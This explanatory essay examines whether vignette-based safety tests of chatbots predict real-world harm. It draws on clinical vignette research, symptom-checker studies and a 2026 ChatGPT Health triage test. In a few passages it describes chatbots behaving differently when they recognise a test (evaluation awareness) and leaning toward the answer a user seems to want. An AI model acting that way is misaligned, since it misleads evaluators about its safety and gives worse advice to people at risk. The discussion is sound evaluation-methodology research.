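# Do vignette-based safety studies of chatbots predict harm in real use?

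## What a vignette study measures and what predicting harm would take

A vignette is a short scenario that researchers write and present to a chatbot, clinician or study participant so they can score the response. The method predates its use on chatbots. Social scientists also use vignettes, which Jenkins and Noone define in *Vignettes* as compact scenarios for drawing data from research participants. In medicine, the scenario is usually a brief case history of an invented patient. In the Dutch study *Patient factors that influence clinicians’ decision making in self-management support*, researchers randomly varied the patient's characteristics across case histories and asked general practitioners and practice nurses what they would do.

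Vignettes cost little, and researchers can randomly vary one detail to see how the answer changes. *Surveys in clinical research* lists these advantages but cautions that a vignette is a static summary that readers may interpret differently, so the results may be less robust than those from meetings with real patients.

In much of the current research on chatbot safety, researchers write a message as if from a person in a medical emergency or a suicidal crisis, send it to a system such as ChatGPT, and measure the failure rate, which is the share of replies that are unsafe or wrong. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most studies of chatbots and suicide risk have used single messages written by the researchers, which are a poor match for real use.

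External validity is the extent to which a result found under test conditions holds in real use. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged in 52% of 64 responses to emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the case needed. Published tests and data from real use have disagreed, so a figure like this can't be assumed to hold for real patients. Most of the evidence comes from health and mental health, because those fields have both kinds of data.

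### One scenario in three forms

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman came home on Sunday after a ten-hour flight. Her left calf is swollen and sore, and she has been short of breath since this morning. Together, these suggest that a blood clot may have travelled from her leg to her lungs, and she should go to an emergency department now.

In the exam-style form, the researcher writes the case in the third person and states the flight, the calf and the breathlessness, and perhaps an oxygen reading. The prompt ends by telling the chatbot to pick one letter: A for staying at home and keeping watch, B for an appointment in the coming weeks, C for one in the next day or two, and D for emergency care now. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same four options for this forced choice. Any letter but D is a failure, so scoring takes no judgement. But the chatbot cannot ask a question or give the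 conditional advice it might give in an open conversation, such as "see your doctor tomorrow, but go in tonight if your breathing gets worse".

The same case as a free-text message might read: "my leg's been killing me since I flew back on sunday and now the stairs leave me puffed, is this just jet lag?" With a message like this, somebody has to read the reply and decide what it recommends. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for example, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) pasted each of 50 vignettes into a new conversation as the only message, with no instructions. Two urologists then sorted every reply by whether it recommended emergency care, a routine appointment or observation at home.

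A simulated user is a language model that plays a person talking to the chatbot under test. The researcher writes a profile for it, for example that the woman is 34, she has flown, her calf hurts, she wants to hear that she can go to work tomorrow, and she mentions her breathing only if the chatbot asks about it. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in adolescent mental health, clinicians described the teenager's age and history, the people around them, the support available to them, what had prompted them to open the chatbot and what they wanted from it. The researchers picked a model after a blinded comparison by clinicians, and it played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. Clinicians or another language model, called an LLM judge, can then score the conversation.

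The medical facts and the right answer are the same in all three forms, but one chatbot could easily have a different failure rate on each. The exam question states the decisive symptom, the free-text message mentions it only in passing in a remark about stairs, and in the simulated conversation the chatbot has to ask questions to find it. The simulated conversation also adds a source of error, because the simulator may not behave like a patient. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users were too agreeable to be realistic, even when researchers built them with the best available models.

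### From the reply to the injury

Medical device makers have standard terms for describing how a fault can lead to injury. *Risk Basics For Medical Devices*, a US Food and Drug Administration training course by Tartal, takes them from the international standard ISO 14971. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to the hazard. Harm is the resulting injury or damage. The probability of harm is P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. Risk combines P with the severity of the harm.

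In *Application of Risk Management Principles for Medical Devices*, another course from the same agency, Wilbon gives an example that fits chatbots well. A patient gets an incorrect test result, and the doctor believes it and administers insulin. The patient's blood sugar drops and he or she has a seizure. If the doctor had doubted the result and repeated the test, the faulty device would have caused no harm.

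The woman with the sore calf comes to harm in four steps: she is in a dangerous situation, the chatbot tells her to rest and book an appointment, she stays at home, and the clot injures her. A vignette study measures only the second step, how the chatbot replies to the situation. The researcher chooses the situation in advance, so the study doesn't measure how often it occurs. No real patient reads the reply, so nobody can act on it or be harmed. A failure rate therefore counts only unsafe responses, not the harm that might follow from them.

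Whether a chatbot's bad advice leads to harm depends partly on whether people follow it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants, 75% of those who spent 20 minutes discussing health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives the share for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations as 60%. Both figures are self-reported, and records of behaviour can look quite different. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of triage tools with real patients. In one study, of an American self-triage tool for COVID-19, 53% of the patients whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.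 Since some people ignore sound advice, some presumably ignore bad advice too.

Harm can also arise without any single reply that a scorer would mark as unsafe, so a test that scores replies one at a time could miss it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes users who drift over days or weeks into delusional conviction or suicidal crisis, and others who lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from the people around them. Morrin adds that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, so even a complete transcript does not reliably show how a person is doing.

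### The harm formula and a two-model example

Putting the links together gives a formula for the harm to expect from a chatbot:

expected harm = sum over situations of (number of conversations × base rate × failure rate × chance the user acts on the reply × severity)

The number of conversations is the total the product handles. The base rate is the share of them that involve one kind of situation, so multiplying the two gives the number of conversations of that kind. Severity here means the average loss when a user acts on a bad reply, including the times when nothing happens. Every term except the total can differ between situations, so the formula calculates the harm for each situation and adds the results instead of multiplying averages.

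Vignettes can supply the failure rate, but even that depends on what the scorers count as a failure. In a Finnish study in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, a symptom checker gave safe advice to 97.6% of 877 patients and under-triaged 17.2% of the 877. Both figures are correct because the definition of "safe" included milder kinds of under-triage.

The base rate, by contrast, comes from outside the test, because researchers choose the mix of cases in a vignette set. Cai and colleagues made 25 of their 50 cases emergencies and warn readers to interpret the accuracy figures accordingly. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would score 50% on that set and miss no emergency. The mix in real use is very different. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit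 indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first percentage is of users and the second is of messages, so they aren't interchangeable. The company's own tests use conversations that its staff selected because models tend to fail on them, and it cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning the conversations real users have with the released product.

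An invented example shows how the mix of extreme and mild scenes can matter. Researchers test two models on a set that is half extreme scenes and half mild ones. Model A fails in 40% of the extreme scenes and 2% of the mild ones, while Model B fails in 20% and 4%. In real use, only 1% of conversations are extreme.

| | Model A | Model B | Safer on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in extreme scenes | 40% | 20% | B |
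| Failure rate in mild scenes | 2% | 4% | A |
| Average on the test (half extreme) | 21% | 12% | B |
| Failure rate in real use (1% extreme) | 2.4% | 4.2% | A |
| Harm per 10,000 real conversations, if an extreme failure is 100 times as severe | 4,198 | 2,396 | B |

Model A's test average is half of 40% plus half of 2%, or 21%. Model B's is half of 20% plus half of 4%, or 12%. If 100 of 10,000 real conversations are extreme and 9,900 are mild, A fails in 40 extreme and 198 mild ones, 238 in all. B fails in 20 extreme and 396 mild ones, 416 in all. So A fails less often in real use, although it did much worse on the test.

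Weighting failures by severity reverses the ranking again. If a failure in a mild scene causes one unit of harm and a failure in an extreme scene causes 100, model A causes 4,198 units (4,000 from extreme scenes and 198 from mild ones) and model B causes 2,396 (2,000 and 396). Model B has 20 fewer extreme failures than model A but 198 more mild ones, so it is the safer model if an extreme failure is at least about ten times as bad as a mild one.

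That calculation assumes that users act on bad advice equally often in mild and extreme scenes. If they followed it 75% of the time in mild scenes and 60% in extreme ones, the break-even point would rise from about 10 to about 12, and a larger gap would raise it further. The two percentages come from the British trial and are only an illustration.

The ranking can flip because each model fails less often in one kind of scene. If B had failed less often than A in both extreme and mild scenes, no change in the mix would have made A safer than B, provided that users treat the two models' bad replies alike and the failures are equally serious. When researchers publish failure rates for each kind of situation instead of a single average, readers can check this and apply their own base rates.

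### Four things a test might predict

Whether vignettes "predict" real use depends on which prediction one has in mind, and there are at least four:

- that a certain failure can occur at all;
- which of two models is safer;
- whether a new version of a model is better or worse than the old one;
- how often failures happen in real use, as an absolute rate.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make similar distinctions when they check their own forecasts. They ask whether the list of known failure types was complete, whether each type became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rate was to the real one. They call the last standard the most ambitious, since accurate rates also give the direction of change.

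One unsafe reply to one plausible message is enough to show that a chatbot can fail, even without knowing the base rate. But finding no failures in a set of vignettes doesn't show that none can occur, since the vignettes may have missed the situations where they happen.

Comparing two models requires the mix and the severities to be roughly right, or one model to do better on every kind of case. It also requires enough vignettes. Cai and colleagues collected 150 responses from each of six chatbots, whose accuracy ranged from 80.67% to 94.00%, and none of the 15 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two products may also attract different users, in which case their base rates differ too.

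Comparing two versions of the same product mostly avoids this last difficulty, because much the same people use both. But developers can train a new version on published test prompts, and Morrin notes that a fixed set of prompts then loses its value as a test of that model. The score goes up, but behaviour in other conversations may not have changed.

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why conventional tests before release reveal little about the absolute rate of harm, and predicting that rate would require addressing all three. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use a chatbot. Their prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, because the people who assemble them look for prompts that provoke failures. Models also sometimes recognise that they are probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Better sampling would help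 with the first two problems. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a scene can be typical of real use and still look like a test.

### Field evidence and its blind spots

Field evidence is data from real use. It comes in four main kinds, and each leaves out part of the chain from situation to injury.

- User logs contain what people actually typed and what the chatbot answered. Researchers can review a sample of them for safety, which is an ecological audit, or replay past conversations up to a user's message and let a new model write the next reply, which is a deployment simulation. The main blind spot is everything that happens after the user closes the window. Even inside the window, rare failures are hard to count. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read only conversations that automatic screening had picked out, and they accordingly describe their rate of missed cases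 as a lower bound.
- Clinical pilots put a chatbot in front of real patients, and researchers can follow those patients afterwards. Pilots are small, though, and staff often watch over them, so they may miss rare injuries and the things people do when nobody is supervising. They are also scarce. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of triage tools in real primary care up to November 2025 and found four. None of the four involved generative AI, and none assessed adverse events.
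- Medical records cover large populations and contain diagnoses and injuries, the far end of the chain. A case shows up only if the person sought care, the chatbot came up in conversation and the clinician wrote it down. The notes also rarely settle whether the chatbot caused the episode or merely accompanied it.
- Incident reports come from users, families, journalists and doctors. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that no government requires reports of harmful chatbot incidents in the way that many require them for medicines and devices, and that most people have never heard of the databases that collect them. The reports can establish that something happened. They have no denominator, so they cannot yield a rate.

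Trials in which volunteers act out a scenario with a chatbot fall between vignettes and field evidence. They add a person who has to describe symptoms and interpret the reply. Reiter still excludes them from a survey of real-world harm, arguing that real patients care far more about the answer and bring their own knowledge and preconceptions.

No single source covers the whole chain, so Morrin asks that patients donate their transcripts with consent and that researchers link them to health records.

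### When a test finds no failures

Safety studies sometimes report that a failure never occurred. Medical statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to interpret such results. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths.

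If the true probability of a failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is above 30 or so. A clean record over 60 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, and one over 300 cases with a rate of up to about 1%.

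Responses in vignette studies are often not independent. In the urology test, four of the six chatbots recommended emergency care in every one of their 75 responses to emergencies. With n = 75, the upper bound on the rate of missed emergencies is 4%. But Cai and colleagues got the 75 responses by submitting 25 vignettes three times each, and a chatbot that gets a vignette right once will usually get it right again. Counting vignettes instead of responses gives n = 25 and a bound of about 11%. Both bounds apply only to cases like the ones in the set, not to real patients who describe the same conditions badly or leave out half the symptoms.

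Treating the bound as an estimate is also a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent was known to cause serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so anyone who took 1.8% as the new agent's risk would reject it as twelve times as risky. When Winkler, Smith and Fryback started from what doctors knew about the old agent and updated on the 167 patients, they estimated the risk at 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%. They recommend using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

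The same arithmetic explains why developers do not rely on real conversations alone. Reviewers would need to check 3,000 messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and find no failures, to bring the upper bound on the failure rate in such messages down to 0.1%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain these signs, so reviewers would have to draw about six million messages at random to find 3,000. The company gives this rarity as its reason for also running tests on hand-picked difficult cases, which supply many relevant conversations but do not reflect their proportions in real use.

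## How well vignettes predicted the behaviour of doctors and symptom checkers

Health researchers compared vignettes with real practice long before chatbots existed. They gave doctors written cases and also sent actors with the same complaints to the doctors' clinics. These actors, called standardised patients, arrive unannounced, act out one illness and record what the doctor did right after the visit. The doctors take them for ordinary patients, so researchers treat the actors' reports as the gold standard for measuring practice. The visits are expensive and complicated to arrange, according to the University of California, San Francisco's announcement of one of these studies (UCSF, 2004), so a cheap written substitute would be valuable.

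### American doctors did slightly better in practice

*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a 1997 study of 20 doctors, ten chosen at random from each of two medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each doctor faced eight cases, covering four common conditions, both in writing and with an actor playing the patient. The researchers scored the written answers, the actors' reports and the medical records of the actors' visits against one checklist based on national guidelines and local expert panels. The doctors met 76.2% of the criteria according to the actors, 71.0% in the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records.

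*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites and got 73%, 68% and 63%. It concluded that vignettes are a valid way to measure clinical practice and particularly useful for comparing quality within and between sites.

In both trials, the medical records matched the actors' reports less closely than the vignettes did. Doctors do things they never write down, so data from real use can be less accurate than a good test. The vignettes still underestimated the doctors, who did about five percentage points better with the actors, perhaps because their written answers left out some of what they do by habit.

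The trials did not test whether vignettes predict harm. Peabody and colleagues did not determine whether the patients of low-scoring doctors had worse health, and each score came from a single visit.

Vignettes can also predict doctors' average behaviour well but individual doctors' behaviour badly, if the errors cancel out. For *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* (2022), Zeng, Cai and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to primary care providers in seven Chinese cities, and later gave the same providers the same cases on a computer. On average, the providers gave 21% of the necessary treatments to the actors and 20% in the computer cases. But the agreement between each provider's two scores was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For laboratory tests and scans, the agreement was about zero, and the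 providers ordered 57% of the necessary ones on the computer but only 18% for the actors.

The software may have caused some of the mismatch, since providers had to type keywords to find the questions they wanted to ask. Only 80 of the 268 providers took part in the computer test, which left 146 pairs of scores. Still, the study gives a reason not to use vignette scores to choose between two doctors, even though vignettes get the average about right.

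### The know-do gap in India

Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, found much larger differences in rural Bihar, India. They studied 340 practitioners who treated sick children. Of these practitioners, 80% had no medical degree. In the vignette interviews, a researcher described a two-year-old with diarrhoea and a child with pneumonia, and read out scripted answers to the practitioner's questions. An actor playing the child's father also visited each practitioner unannounced, presenting the diarrhoea case to 178 of them and the pneumonia case to 162.

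The right treatment for the diarrhoea case is oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and prevent dehydration. In the vignette, 72.4% of practitioners said they would offer the salts, but only 17.4% offered them to the actor. The share who prescribed potentially harmful drugs, such as unnecessary antibiotics, without any salts was 20.9% in the vignette and 71.9% with the actor. Researchers call this difference between knowledge and practice the know-do gap.

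The size of the gap between the vignette and the visit by the actor depends heavily on how answers are scored. Most practitioners who offered the salts in the vignette added drugs that the child did not need. If those answers count as wrong, 3.5% of practitioners were right in the vignette and none with the actor, so the gap shrinks from 55 percentage points to 3.5.

For pneumonia, practitioners did about equally badly in both settings, with 8.8% choosing the correct drugs in the vignette and 13.0% with the actor. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that practitioners may consider pneumonia more critical and try harder. But the share who prescribed any antibiotic fell from 84% in the vignette to 64% with the actor, because a fifth of practitioners gave the actor no treatment. Some of them may have wanted to see the child first.

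The vignettes also poorly predicted which practitioners were dangerous. Practitioners who asked more of the right questions in the diarrhoea vignette also asked the actor more of them, but Mohanan and colleagues found no sign that they prescribed fewer harmful drugs. For pneumonia, the vignette score predicted neither how many of the right questions practitioners asked the actor nor how many harmful drugs they prescribed.

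Other studies have found gaps of varying size between vignette answers and practice. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* covers two studies in which providers saw an actor pretending to have symptoms of tuberculosis, then answered a vignette with the same script some weeks later. The share who chose a chest X-ray or sputum test was higher in the vignette, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* reports that the gap among community health workers in Ethiopia was 16 points for assessing pneumonia and 21 for diarrhoea.

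Experiments in India have tested several explanations for why providers fail to prescribe rehydration salts for child diarrhea. Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?*, randomly varied what patients asked for. When patients expressed a preference for the salts, providers prescribed them 27 percentage points more often. They estimate that providers' belief that patients do not want the salts explains 42% of the failure to prescribe them, while shortages explain 6% and financial incentives 5%.

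*Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, describes a survey of 2,282 private providers in two Indian states. Half of them correctly said in a vignette that they would not prescribe antibiotics for a child with viral diarrhoea, but 62% of that half prescribed them to an actor who described the same case. The gap was widest among the providers with the least training. The paper on the survey, *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025), attributes the gap to providers' belief that patients want antibiotics. A separate choice experiment suggested that patients do not prefer providers who give them.

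These findings suggest why vignettes predicted behaviour much better in the American clinics. The American doctors had medical degrees and worked in large institutions, while most of the Bihar practitioners had no medical degree and ran private practices. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* raises particular concern about practitioners who work alone with little oversight. The measures also differed. The American score averaged over a long checklist of questions, examinations and treatments, whereas the widest gaps in Bihar were in the single decision of what to prescribe, where providers felt pressure from patients.

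### Symptom checkers and the 45 standard cases

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that take a person's symptoms and suggest possible diagnoses and how urgently to seek care. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes: 15 emergencies, 15 cases that needed an ordinary appointment and 15 suited to self-care. The triage advice was right in 57% of 532 evaluations overall, and in 80% of those for emergencies, 55% for appointment cases and 33% for self-care cases, so when the tools were wrong, they mostly recommended more urgent care than was needed.

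Most later studies followed this study's procedure, which *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes. Researchers take cases from textbooks and other medical sources, two doctors agree on the right answers, and someone else enters the cases into the tools. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reused the same 45 cases five years later. The right answers are open to dispute, however. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* reports that researchers found "significant variability of medical opinion" when they gave symptom checker vignettes to independent panels of doctors.

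Comparisons with real patients were slow to follow. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, note that tens of millions of people used symptom checkers every year, but there was little evidence on their accuracy when patients with urgent conditions used them directly. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, found poor diagnostic accuracy in almost every study. The exception used data from 59 real patients at a student health centre, and the tool's classifications agreed closely with their diagnoses. But that study tested one tool on a narrow group of patients, all of whom went on to get treatment at the centre, so it doesn't show that vignettes underestimated symptom checkers in general.

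Researchers can also build vignettes from real cases that went wrong. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test of a symptom checker on cases that people had reported to the authorities because the original triage was incorrect. The symptom checker's advice was accurate in 91% of these cases and safe in 94%. Cases that humans triage incorrectly are evidently not always hard for software, so vignettes based on past human errors may miss the cases where the software fails.

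### Sampling vignettes from real users

In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the standard cases with descriptions by real people. They drew on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that researchers should sample test cases from the situations they want to generalise to. Varying one detail at a time can separate details that occur together in real life. For example, chest pain and breathlessness probably mean a heart attack at 85 but a panic attack at 20, so changing only the patient's age changes the medical problem.

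Kopka and colleagues built their set in six steps:

1. They defined the situation of interest: a person without medical training has new symptoms and is deciding whether and where to seek care.
2. They collected every new post over 14 days in June 2023 from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions. This gave 8,794 posts, or 5,388 after they removed duplicates and posts longer than 1,000 characters.
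3. They set quotas for each type of symptom, using data on what people enter into a symptom checker. The 45 places included five for muscle and bone pain, for example, and one for chest pain.
4. They drew posts at random and rejected any that did not fit, such as those from people who had already seen a doctor, gave laboratory values or needed a picture to make sense. They read 526 posts to fill the 45 places.
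5. They corrected typing errors and standardised units, but otherwise left the wording alone.
6. Two doctors independently decided how urgent each case was and then settled their disagreements.

The researchers gave the new vignettes to 198 laypeople, 12 symptom checkers and five language models, including GPT-4. They compared the results with those on Semigran's 45 cases. The table shows the percentage of correct triage decisions.

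| | Emergencies | Ordinary appointment | Self-care | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, standard cases | 67.5 | 68.4 | 46.7 | 60.9 |
| Laypeople, Reddit cases | 78.6 | 73.2 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| Symptom checkers, standard cases | 54.4 | 60.6 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Symptom checkers, Reddit cases | 75.0 | 76.4 | 46.8 | 67.8 |
| Language models, standard cases | 66.7 | 88.0 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| Language models, Reddit cases | 50.0 | 95.3 | 6.2 | 67.6 |

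The language models' overall accuracy was about ten points higher on the Reddit cases than on the standard ones, but the mix of cases can account for nearly all of that. The published percentages imply that the Reddit set contained two emergencies, 30 cases for an ordinary appointment and 13 for self-care. If the models had been as accurate at each level of urgency as they were on the standard cases, this mix alone would have raised their overall score from 57.8% to 67.0%. A tool that always advised an ordinary appointment would have scored 66.7% on the Reddit cases, almost as much as the language models, but only 33.3% on the standard ones.

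For the symptom checkers, the new mix of cases would have raised accuracy only from 48.9% to about 52%. Most of their improvement must have other causes, and realistic wording is only one possible cause. The results on the standard cases came from 2020, and the apps may have improved by the time two students entered the Reddit cases in late 2023 and early 2024. Kopka and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if either student obtained it, and the students' results differed. The advice was safe in 84% of cases for one student and 92% for the other.

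The rankings also changed. Drugs.com fell from first to seventh among the 12 symptom checkers, while the British health service's NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. GPT-4 came first among the language models on both sets, but Llama 2 moved from last to second. The five models' scores on the Reddit cases, adjusted for difficulty, were within 3.4 points of each other, so their order on those cases means little.

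The study shows that the choice of vignettes can change the results, but it can't show which set better predicts real use. Kopka and colleagues had no record of what happened to the people who wrote the posts, and they used two doctors' judgements of short descriptions as the right answers. The symptom checkers also couldn't get answers to follow-up questions that the posts did not cover. The researchers cite work in other fields where representative test cases predicted real-world results better. That work is a reason to expect the same here, but it doesn't test whether this is true of symptom checkers.

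Because the set contains only two emergencies, it also provides almost no evidence about the most dangerous failures. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to address this. The researchers started from all contacts with Germany's on-call medical service, weighted each vignette by the number of real assessments it represents, and made sure to include rare emergencies. A test can then contain enough emergencies to measure the failure rate, while the weights provide the base rates needed to estimate how often failures would occur among the service's patients.

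### What carries over to chatbots

Fatigue and payment for prescriptions can make doctors treat patients differently from how they answer vignettes, but neither affects a chatbot. If a tester and a patient send the same message to the same model, with the same settings and conversation history, the replies should differ only by chance. A gap between test and use must therefore come from differences in what the model receives or how people use its replies.

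Chatbots are sensitive to wording and to whether the prompt makes them pick from fixed answers, so small differences in the input can matter. The Indian experiments suggest that what the user wants to hear could matter too. Money explained little of the know-do gap there, while providers' beliefs about what patients wanted explained much more. Chatbots may also lean towards the answer a user seems to want, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies. The woman with the sore calf hopes to hear that she can go to work tomorrow. A neutral case history leaves that hope out, so a chatbot could pass the vignette but give her worse advice.

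The average results of the American trials are less reassuring about a single chatbot than they appear. They cover many doctors, whose individual errors could cancel out, while a safety study may cover just one model that gives similar advice to millions of people. However, researchers can test that model on thousands of cases, far more than the eight that each doctor faced in 1997.

Doctors also know that a vignette is a test, whereas they believe the actor is a real patient. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can likewise make a chatbot behave differently in tests than in real use. The closest equivalent to an unannounced actor would be a test conversation that the model cannot distinguish from a real one.

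## ChatGPT Health and the emergency triage test of 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy and colleagues began the test that produced the 52% under-triage figure, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in February. Other researchers have since tried the same vignettes on other systems and in other formats. Their results help separate the product's weaknesses from the effects of the test.

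### The prompt and the cases

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The researchers made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by varying the patient's race and gender, whether relatives or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. They entered each of the 960 prompts into a new conversation on the ordinary ChatGPT Health website.

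The prompts did not look much like messages from worried people. Each opened with a question about what "these results" might mean and how urgently to act, even in the version that contained no results. Symptoms and history followed under headings, and the fuller version included a table of lab values with reference ranges. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence as a percentage. If it would normally ask questions, it had to "still choose the best TRIAGE option using what's here".

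Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the right answers. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one right letter, and the other half were edge cases with two acceptable letters. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to the study, gives the reasons for these answers. In one edge case, a patient who has had two short spells of arm numbness in a week may be at risk of a stroke. Both C (a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (emergency care now) are acceptable because the choice depends on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient within a day. A swollen calf after a long flight is also an edge case between C and D if the patient isn't breathless, unlike the woman in the earlier example.

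The table shows the results for the clear cases.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: emergency care now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale. In the non-urgent cases, its advice was too urgent in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it also had measurements. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no laboratory results, so the 95% rate may be closer to what they would get.

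### The two emergencies behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, a 23-year-old had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 5 of 32 responses. In all 33 failures it chose C, advising the patient to see a doctor within two days.

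In its explanations for the asthma case, ChatGPT Health often noted that the flare was persistent or unstable, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In some ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition correctly but did not tell the patient to go to an emergency department.

During peer review, a referee questioned whether so few emergencies could support the main claim. The researchers then added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. The researchers ran these added prompts on January 27, so OpenAI may have changed the model since the original test.

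Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 failures in 192 responses, or 17%. This figure also depends on which cases the researchers chose, so it is no better an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies. The referee also observed that the answers barely changed across the 16 variants, so the 960 tests were not really separate.

### Relatives' remarks and the crisis banner

The study reports that, in edge cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends minimised the symptoms. The recommendation differed from the baseline in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. The remarks rarely led to unsafe advice, since only 3 of all 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the doctors considered acceptable.

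The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases that needed emergency care or a doctor within two days. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with the remark and 20 of 112 without it. Race and gender had no significant effect either, but there were too few failures to rule out a large difference between Black and white patients.

The researchers also recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the American suicide and crisis line. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results. After a referee asked for more evidence, the researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, using 14 vignettes and collecting 224 responses. The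 banner appeared in 41 of those responses, and it never appeared for ten of the vignettes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing more often for patients who had not identified a method, but the evidence for that is weak. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to those without a method. Each total comes from one scenario, because the other two in each group never triggered the banner. The inconsistency is much better supported, because adding normal blood results should not decide whether a suicidal person sees a crisis line. It is also a product failure, and tests of the underlying model alone would have missed it.

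### Why the authors consider the test conservative

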